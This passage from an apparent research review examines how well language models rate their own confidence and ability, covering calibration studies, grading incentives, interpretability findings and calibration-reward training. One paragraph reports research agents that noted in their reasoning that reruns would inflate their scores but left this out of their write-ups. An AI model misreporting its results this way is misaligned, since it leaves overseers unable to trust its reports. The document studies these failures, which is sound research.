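For someone deciding what to delegate to a model, its strengths and weaknesses matter more than its overall score. A model could rate its overall ability inaccurately and still correctly rate itself better at reading comprehension than at medicine.

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) is mainly about how to stop a model from losing old skills when it learns new ones. It also tests this kind of self-knowledge in an appendix, by comparing confidence with accuracy for three small Qwen models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU and HellaSwag.

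The models didn't state their confidence. The researchers calculated it from how likely each model found the possible answers. For question *i*, option *k* has a loss *ℓᵢₖ*, which is lower when the model finds that option more likely, and confidence is the favoured option's share:

$$c_i = \max_k \frac{e^{-\ell_{ik}}}{\sum_{k'} e^{-\ell_{ik'}}}$$

They then averaged the confidence for each set of questions and checked whether sets with higher confidence also had higher accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the sets by confidence and by accuracy gave the same order.

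| Model | ECE on answers | AUROC on answers | Rank correlation across the seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.331 | 0.681 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.238 | 0.756 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.069 | 0.787 | 0.857 |

Qwen3-4B was better than Qwen3-1.7B at rating individual answers on both measures, but slightly worse at ranking the sets. To see how this can happen, suppose a model's true accuracy on three tasks is 60%, 70% and 80%. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 99% is far too high, but it puts the tasks in the right order. Confidence of 72%, 70% and 74% is much closer to the truth on average, but it is higher for the hardest task than for the second hardest.

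The experiment shows that calibration and ranking can diverge, but not that they usually do. With seven sets, swapping two neighbours in the confidence ranking can produce the difference between 0.679 and 0.607. With so few sets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Only the newest model's does, and that model was the best on every measure.

### Grading a few questions instead

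Instead of asking a model how good it is at a task, one can test it on a few examples. Cho and colleagues drew a few questions at random from each set and used the model's accuracy on them to estimate its accuracy on the rest. They repeated this 100 times. The table compares the average error of these estimates, in percentage points, with the error from using the model's mean confidence.

| Model | Mean confidence | 4 graded questions | 16 graded questions | 64 graded questions |
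|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6 | 14 | 7 | 4 |

For the two older models, four graded questions gave a better estimate than confidence did. For Qwen3.5-4B, confidence gave a slightly more accurate estimate than 16 graded questions did, and it needs no answer key. Well-calibrated confidence can save some grading, but someone has to grade answers first to check whether a model is well calibrated.

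The errors are close to what simple sampling predicts. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the standard error of an estimate from *n* questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, this is about 11 points with 16 questions and 6 with 64. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

Reliably ranking tasks by a model's accuracy takes more graded questions than roughly estimating that accuracy. If a model gets 70% right on one task and 80% on another, grading 16 questions from each would put the two in the right order only about three times in four. With 64 questions from each, this rises to about nine times in ten.

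Accurate self-ratings are most useful when testing a model takes the most time and effort. Multiple-choice questions are quick to grade, but a single agent task can take most of a day, and the trial tasks have to resemble the ones the model will do later. However, agents have tended to overrate themselves on these long tasks.

### Underrating ability and overrating success

Claude Fable 5.2 underestimated itself in one test and overestimated itself in another. In Variengien's test, it and the other recent models guessed their ECI too low. When Cole and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on long engineering tasks, all of them forecast higher scores than they got. Barkan and colleagues found that several older models became more overconfident as they worked through a task.

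These errors are compatible because success depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the ability of the model. Suppose both are on the same scale, and the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

A model with an ability of 3 has a 27% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 4. If the model estimates its ability at 2 and the task's difficulty at 1, it will predict a 73% chance. This prediction is far too high even though the model underestimated its ability, because it underestimated the difficulty by more.

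But a model may not combine the two estimates. It could rate its general ability from what people have written about earlier models, and rate a task from how familiar the instructions look or how convincing its finished work seems. The two ratings would then be largely unrelated, and correcting one would not change the other.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Using a few hundred tasks with reliable audits, researchers would ask one model, in separate sessions, to estimate its ECI, the share of the tasks it would solve, and its chance of solving each one. They would then repeat the questions after telling the model its real name and score. If its task predictions rose along with its estimate of its general ability, the two would be connected, and correcting a low general estimate would worsen the model's overconfidence on tasks. If only the general estimate rose, the two would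 be largely separate. Further sessions with a false, lower score would show whether the model was using the score's value or merely reacting to being given a score.

The researchers should also ask the model how likely a different model, with a known success rate, is to solve each task. If it overestimated the other model's chances as much as its own, it would be underestimating how hard the tasks are in general. If its estimates for the other model were accurate, it would be overconfident only about its own work.

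## Why do self-ratings and performance come apart?

Language models tend to overestimate their chances of success on hard questions and long tasks, while some recent models underestimate their general ability. A bias in one direction could not produce both errors. Proposed causes include how tests are graded, instruction tuning, models' limited access to their own workings, uneven knowledge, and training text about older systems.

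### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring encourages models to guess. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

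Suppose a model's best answer has a chance *p* of being right. Answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score even when *p* is 1%. Kalai and his co-authors propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's chance of being right, *p*, exceeds the threshold, *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. With a threshold of 0, wrong answers lose nothing, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

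Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for declining to answer. Such scoring can favour a less reliable model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

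The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined to respond if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer choosing methods by accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the reward for declining in the prompt and scored the models accordingly, the method improved the scores.

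Without the consistency check, the models were still too willing to answer. In some runs, the prompt said that declining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer. All four models declined more often as the reward rose, but each would have scored higher by declining every question. So fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right in the first case, and fewer than 90% in the second.

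The models may have overestimated their chances, or they may have kept a habit of answering learned under ordinary grading. Gemini 3 Flash showed signs of this habit in the experiment by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. Its ratings helped predict its errors, but it rarely declined to answer. The grading explanation would look much weaker if models trained from the start with announced penalties still answered below the threshold.

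This explanation may be right about guessing, but it doesn't account for inflated stated confidence. A grader that checks only the answer awards the same point whether the model adds "99% sure" or "40% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that training improves what developers measure, and that developers generally don't measure calibration. That could explain why errors in stated confidence persist, but not why most of them are overestimates.

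### What instruction tuning changes

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text and has not yet been instruction-tuned. This training penalises miscalibration directly, because the penalty at each step is −log of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives one continuation a 90% chance and the only alternative 10%, but the first comes next 70% of the time. The model's average penalty is 0.76, and it would fall to 0.61 if the model gave the first continuation 70%.

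Kalai and colleagues use a more general form of this argument to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Calibration doesn't prevent errors, though. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Instruction tuning pursues other goals, such as following requests and pleasing raters. To separate its effect from that of the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the tuned models without that format. These are the average expected calibration errors (ECE) of their six models on MMLU:

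| How they measured confidence | Base model | Tuned, without chat format | Tuned, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Tuning made calibration worse by every measure, and most of the decline remained when the researchers removed the chat format. *SupportCal* (2026) also finds that base models are generally better calibrated than their tuned versions on medical exam questions.

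However, tuning can't be the only cause of inflated stated confidence, because the base models' stated percentages were already poor. In the last three rows, the models rated all four options separately, so a model that gave every option 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. The base models' stated percentages had an ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.06 for their option probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite the suggestion that models imitate how people express certainty. Base models also have no training in following instructions, so they may be bad at using a rating scale.

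### Why raters' preferences could raise confidence

In a common form of instruction tuning, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so any bias in the reward model can spread to the language model.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tests whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence. The researchers attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same response and gave both versions to reward models. The reward models consistently preferred the version with the high score, even when people had rejected the response. A language model trained on these rewards could get higher rewards by stating more confidence without improving its answers.

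The bias in people's own judgments seems to be narrower. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters penalised phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I think", but did not favour phrases that strengthen one, such as "I'm certain". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for strengthened statements and −1.86 for weakened ones.

The same study found that models trained on raters' preferences used more phrases that strengthen a claim than phrases that weaken one. Base models and models trained only to follow instructions did the opposite. This fits the idea that learning from raters makes models sound more certain. But *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that both instruction tuning and preference tuning can make models overconfident, so raters' preferences are probably not the only cause.

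If raters' preferences cause the problem, a language model trained with a reward model that ignores confidence should have less inflated ratings. Tuning doesn't affect all models equally. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) reports differences between models of similar ability, and suggests that tuning may sometimes help models develop self-knowledge.

### Components that raise stated confidence

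Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of high ratings inside two small instruction-tuned models, each with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced confident wrong answers with the correct ones and compared the model's internal activity in the two cases.

In cases where the correct answer made the model *less* confident, a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the difference. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 1% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones in these cases.

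Changing the activity of the ten most important components also improved calibration on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. This shows that the components affect the ratings, but not that the models became better at recognising their errors. An overconfidence gap of 57 points is possible only if fewer than half of the answers are right, so lowering every rating, whether the answer was right or wrong, would also greatly reduce the ECE.

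The experiment doesn't show where the components came from either, because both models were instruction-tuned. If the same components raised ratings just as much in the base versions, instruction tuning could not have created them.

### Does a model read its own state?

A model could rate its answer using information from its own internal processing, or it could judge the question and answer as an outsider would. An outsider can tell that a question is obscure or an answer implausible, but not whether this model has reliable knowledge of the subject.

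In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined where a model's stated rating comes from. They mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and found that the model evaluates its answer before anyone asks for a rating. The result of this evaluation is present in the model's activity at the line break immediately after the answer, and the model retrieves it when it has to state its confidence.

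In the most convincing experiment, the researchers took the activity at that line break from a low-confidence question and inserted it at the same place in a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swapping activity between two high-confidence questions had much less effect. The model also gave nearly the same ratings when the researchers blocked its direct access to the question and answer at the moment of rating.

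A model's stated confidence reflects more than how likely it found its own words. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activity just after the answer explained 38%. But more information doesn't necessarily make the rating better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for average token probability.

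Kumaran and colleagues interpret the stored judgment as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Another model could make the same evaluation from the same text. The experiment therefore shows that confidence has an internal source, but it doesn't show that this source contains anything another model couldn't work out.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

The direct test of special access is to have models A and B each predict their own results and the other's. If A is just a better judge, it will predict both models' results better than B does. If each model predicts its own results better than the other model does, each must have some information the other lacks.

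Anthropic's 2022 study found a small advantage of this kind. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. But a model that can predict its answer may not know whether that answer is right. For example, it may correctly predict that it will answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, without realising that the capital is Canberra.

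However, the method Zhang and colleagues tested usually worked almost as well with another model's past results, which suggests that it reflects task difficulty more than self-knowledge. If models predicted their own performance much better than equally capable models could, that would be evidence against the view that models judge themselves mainly as an outsider would.

### Asking models about changes to their own workings

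In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could access their own internal states. The test did not rely on right and wrong answers. He altered part of a model's activity while it processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed and how sure it was. In other runs he changed nothing, so a model that always reported a change would do no better than chance.

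None of the models could detect the changes. In the largest set of runs, which used two of the models, their yes-or-no reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Both models contained the information needed to detect the changes, since a simple classifier that read their activity did so with 96% accuracy in one and 75% in the other. A version of one model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes was right in all 200 test runs.

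The models' confidence in their reports was slightly more informative. For two of the eight models, it predicted better than chance whether the report was correct, with AUROCs of 0.647 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.587 for GLM-4-9B. Ferrara considers only the Qwen result established, because these were the two highest of eight scores and he did not correct for selecting them. Qwen always reported that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 86% when this was true and 62% when it was false.

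The model was rating its confidence in a report about tampering, not in an answer to the benchmark question. The alteration may also have disrupted the part of the model that produces the rating, which would lower the rating even if the model detected nothing. And models are unlikely to learn to report artificial changes that never occur in normal use, so they might have better access to their uncertainty about ordinary questions. The experiment does show that information can be present in a model's activity without appearing in its output.

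Asking for a rating can also change what the rating measures. Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models to rate states such as happiness and interest during conversations, and compared the ratings with measurements of the models' activity. Where the two were clearly related, activity before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and activity after it explained 13.6%. A question about the length of the model's last response shifted the activity just as much. These ratings concern mood rather than competence. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that confidence is different, because the relevant judgment exists before the request. Still, the mood ratings show that a model's self-rating doesn't necessarily reflect its state before the question.

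### Partial and outdated knowledge

Two models can have the same accuracy for different reasons, and this may affect how well they rate themselves. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests this idea. To reduce ability, the researchers used smaller models, partly degraded models' memory, cut their reasoning short, and stored their internal numbers less precisely (quantization). They also tested models that answered from evidence supplied to them.

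Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration and overconfidence. In some narrow ranges of damage, a model lost much of its ability but remained highly confident. Partial or outdated memory caused much more overconfidence than a complete lack of knowledge or reliance on supplied evidence.

Self-ratings may differ from performance because partial knowledge of a fact still produces an answer that looks familiar. For example, a model that learned the name of a town's former mayor has a specific answer ready, and nothing in its memory marks that answer as out of date. If the model had never read about the town, it would have little to suggest who the mayor is.

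This would help explain why overconfidence doesn't simply fall as accuracy rises, and perhaps why models that guessed about equally well on LifeEval differed so much in confidence. It also suggests that a model's calibration on one subject may not predict its calibration well on another where its knowledge is patchier. The explanation would fail if models with the same accuracy had the same average confidence regardless of how they had lost ability. Deliberate damage may differ from the gaps that ordinary training leaves, so the result needs testing on undamaged models with different knowledge cutoffs.

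### Training text about older models

Most of a model's training text predates the model, so the AI systems described in that text are earlier and usually weaker. A model that judges itself by this text will underestimate its general ability.

The evidence that training text determines a model's self-estimate is indirect. If it does, models with similar training text should give similar estimates even when their abilities differ. Variengien found this when he asked Claude Fable 5.2 and the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But web access barely changed his models' estimates, and outdated information can't be the whole explanation if models keep their low estimates when they can look up newer information. Developers may also train models to describe themselves modestly, which would lower their estimates too.

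A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same text, but add many accurate descriptions of recent systems to one copy's training data. If both copies rated their own ability equally low, the age of the training text would not be the cause.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't seem to apply to individual tasks. Older text contains many accounts of AI systems failing at programming, yet the agents in the SWE-bench Pro experiment were far too confident before they started work.

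### Which explanations fit which failures

| Failure | Explanation that fits best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Answering when declining would score higher | Grading that rewards guessing | Whether the model misjudges its chances or ignores them |
| Inflated confidence in wrong answers | Instruction tuning, imitation of people, and partial knowledge | Underconfidence on easy questions |
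| Ratings that barely separate right from wrong | Limited access to the model's own state | Why ratings of trivia answers can separate them well |
| Underrated general ability | Training text about older models | Why web access made so little difference |

Underconfidence on easy questions is the hardest result to explain if training rewards a confident tone. OpenAI's o3 rated itself far too low on the SAT reading questions, although instruction tuning should have raised its ratings. The hard-easy effect can account for this statistically. If tuning also raises ratings, underconfidence would appear only on very easy questions.

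Agents can also be overconfident because they trust the visible tests, which caused most of the error on the long engineering tasks in OWE-Bench. An outside reviewer with the same tests could easily make the same mistake, so giving the agent better access to its own state might not have prevented it.

A model's report can also be misleading when the model has already identified the problem. In Epoch AI's test of research agents, two models wrote in their reasoning that reruns would inflate their scores, but didn't make this clear in their write-ups. Lack of self-knowledge can't explain the omission, because the models had already written the problem down. Pressure to achieve a high score is a better explanation, though Epoch could not rule out confusion.

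## Can training make self-ratings accurate?

Training can make a model's self-ratings much more accurate on the kinds of tasks it was trained on, usually without reducing its performance much. The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar tasks, and trained models can still be confident about mistakes they make every time. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models.

### Training on measured success rates

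The most direct method is supervised training, in which developers show a model the output they want for each input. To train self-ratings, they test the model on many questions, measure how often it answers each one correctly, and train it to state that rate. Anthropic's researchers trained P(IK) this way in 2022.

Developers can also use one attempt per question if they have many similar questions. Each target is then 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, and the rating with the lowest average squared error across those questions is the share answered correctly.

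*Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training improved both calibration and discrimination, including in subjects the models had not trained on, such as medicine and law. But models trained to rate single questions did not get better at comparing their confidence in two questions, and training on comparisons did not improve single ratings. Training on both tasks together produced broader improvements.

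### What the models learn

A model could learn to predict its accuracy in more than one way. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers held whole topics out of training, so a model might train on surgery and pharmacology and then be tested on ophthalmology.

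The researchers defined accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They added a small component that converted the model's internal activity into a rating. The percentages that the models wrote out before training had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04), while the new component's ratings after training had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the difference may come from this change of format. The trained copies could no longer answer questions, so a user would still need the original model to answer them.

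Yax and colleagues then compared the ratings with a measure of how consistently a model would choose the same option. For a question with *M* options, where the model gives option *j* the probability *pⱼ*,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Consistency is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly. The formula takes no account of which option is correct. Suppose a model answers three questions with four options each:

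| Question | Probability on the correct option | Probabilities on the wrong options | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 |
| Capital of Australia | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 |
| Capital of Burkina Faso | 30% | 30%, 20%, 20% | 0.01 |

This model almost always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. A rating based on consistency would therefore be as high for Australia as for France, though it would be low for Burkina Faso, where the model is guessing. Agreement among repeated answers has the same weakness, as the trivia errors of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 showed.

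The trained models' ratings often followed this pattern. On unfamiliar medical topics, the ratings of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It gave high ratings to many questions that it nearly always got wrong. Its ratings never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

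Arithmetic gave the opposite result, as ratings correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The topic left out of training was multiplication by a one-digit number, which closely resembles the harder multiplication in the training data. When the researchers asked arithmetic-trained models about medicine or academic subjects, the ratings followed consistency again. Across all 38,581 test questions, ratings followed consistency more closely the less a question resembled the training data.

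On questions similar to those in its training data, a model seems to learn how well it does on each kind of question, which an outside observer could also learn from its results. On other questions, its ratings follow how consistently it gives the same answer. These ratings are still useful, because a capable model is usually right when its answers are consistent. With longer training on medical and academic questions, ratings came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but they still followed consistency on new topics.

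Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors from its internal state, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiment supports this only for small models that answer factual questions without writing out their reasoning. A model that can check its answer can also use the result of that check.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

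Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of target outputs. The model produces many responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To train reasoning models, developers commonly give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards guessing, as ordinary test grading does.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a probability *q* with each answer and subtracted its squared error from the reward. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

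$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A correct answer rated 80% earns 0.96, and a wrong answer rated 80% earns −0.64. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. For example, if one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, honest ratings earn the model 0.36 on average for the first and 0.09 for the second. Rating the first at 90% would reduce its expected reward to 0.27.

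Other penalties that reward honesty can fail on the choice of answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest rating has an expected reward of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

With the logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 10% chance of being right, rated honestly at 10%, earns about −0.23 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, rated 0%, earns 0. The model therefore earns more by giving a deliberately absurd answer and rating it 0%, unless its best answer has at least about a 65% chance of being right. The squared penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1, the value of a correct answer, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

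Damani and colleagues showed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy 0%. With the squared penalty, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02.

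The logarithmic penalty did less harm on ordinary factual questions, where accuracy was only about 3 points lower than with the squared penalty. But accuracy fell to zero there too when the researchers removed the reward for correctness and trained whole responses on calibration alone.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts in more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA with the paragraphs in place and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics.

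| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward made little difference to accuracy on HotpotQA, since the gap of 0.9 points is well within the margin of error. It also improved calibration more than prompting did. The model trained with the reward wrote out its doubts before giving a rating, but when the researchers prompted the model trained only for correctness to do the same, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

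On a trivia question about who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, both trained models named the wrong person. The model trained only for correctness was 100% confident in its answer, while the other was 25% confident, partly because it did not associate the name with a prominent oceanographer.

On the six other sets, the calibration reward's average ECE of 0.21 is only slightly better than a constant rating would achieve. Replacing all of the correctness-only model's ratings with 63%, that model's accuracy on HotpotQA, would give an average ECE of about 0.24. The trained ratings were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.5 for any constant.

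The hard-easy effect also persisted after the training. On SimpleQA, the model was right 12% of the time and its ECE was 0.34, nearly all of which must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, a much easier set, it was right 91% of the time and its ECE was 0.30. Most of that must be underconfidence, because the model made so few errors. The correctness-only model had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it was almost always certain and usually right.

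Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. Adding the calibration reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Accuracy was almost the same on mathematics (72.7%, compared with 72.9% with the correctness reward alone) and slightly lower on other subjects (50.9%, compared with 52.5%).

Another version did lose accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it on 500 examples of detailed doubts about a solution. It had the best calibration of the mathematics-trained models, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Warning against this in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from its habit of answering with numbers.

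MIT EECS's account of the work, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, says the method cut calibration error by up to 90% while maintaining or improving accuracy on familiar and new tasks. The 90% matches the HotpotQA result, but on unfamiliar questions calibration error fell by about half on average. The mathematics results also show that accuracy can fall.

Other researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni et al., 2026) reports better calibration that carries over to unseen tasks without more training. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. It aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for some loss of accuracy.

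### Agents that search or run code

Training is more complicated for agents because their tools can affect their confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with and without tools, looking only at questions it got wrong in every condition. On HotpotQA, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 86% without tools to 97% after training to use a search engine. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it fell from 97% without tools to 87% after training to run code. A search engine can return a page that seems to support a wrong answer, while running code can reveal a mistake.

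Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with several calibration rewards. They were concerned that the reward used by Damani and colleagues gives a correct answer rated 0% the same score as a wrong answer rated 0%. In their preferred version, a correct answer always earns at least 1 point and a wrong answer never earns more than 0:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

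The constants β₁ and β₂ set the strength of each part. The best rating for the model to state is

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)}$$

This equals *p* only if the two constants are the same. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best with a self-rating of 67%.

The training reduced ECE by up to 68% and improved discrimination. Accuracy stayed competitive with that of agents rewarded only for correctness. The improvements carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search, which returns messier results.

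### Agents on long tasks

An agent on a long task may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state, at every step, the probability that its whole attempt would succeed. The training compared each rating with the attempt's final result and also rewarded the agent for completing the task.

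The main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. ECE across all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. The success rate was 20.1% before training and 18.9% to 20.3% afterwards, so improving the ratings did not clearly reduce the agent's success.

Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average rating fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts tend to be longer. Rating every step at 5.7% would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, which is at best modestly better than the constant rating.

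The ratings did become better at separating successful attempts from failed ones early in an attempt. For the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest ratings, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%.

Hathidara also tested whether the agent was recognising hard tasks or recognising when an attempt was going badly. When he compared attempts at the same task, none of the rewards clearly improved the ratings. However, at most 13 tasks had both a success and a failure before and after training, too few to rule out a moderate improvement. On TextWorld, a set of text games, AUROC within the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps of an attempt, but not over the whole attempt. The success rate on TextWorld rose from 14.6% to 26.2%.

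An agent trained this way could help a user decide which tasks to hand over, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to stop a particular attempt. The raters in the SWE-bench Pro experiment also seemed to do no better after seeing an attempt, although those models weren't trained this way.

### Training or recalibration

Recalibration, which corrects ratings with a formula fitted to past results, needs far less data and computing than training. A hundred audited results are typically enough to bring the average rating within about 5 percentage points of the true success rate, and an ordinary computer can fit the formula almost instantly. Recalibration also works with closed models, because it needs only their ratings and results. To train a model, Damani and colleagues used 640,000 graded answers, 32 for each of 20,000 questions, and needed data-centre chips and access to the model's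 weights.

Training at that scale also requires automatic grading, and it trains a model to predict the grade its answer will receive. The researchers used only problems with numerical answers in the mathematics experiment, because grading errors could make the training unstable. Tests like those in SWE-bench Pro reject some correct solutions, so training coding agents on them would train the agents to predict failure on some tasks they solve correctly.

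Training can, however, improve the order of the ratings, which a standard recalibration formula cannot. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), so recalibration would have lowered nearly all the ratings to about 63%.

A third option is to train a separate model to rate logged answers. It leaves the original model unchanged but can still improve the order, because it reads each question and answer. Damani and colleagues tested this with a second copy of the 7-billion-parameter model:

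| Training questions | Method | Familiar: ECE | AUROC | New: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | Separate rater | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | Calibration reward | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | Separate rater | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

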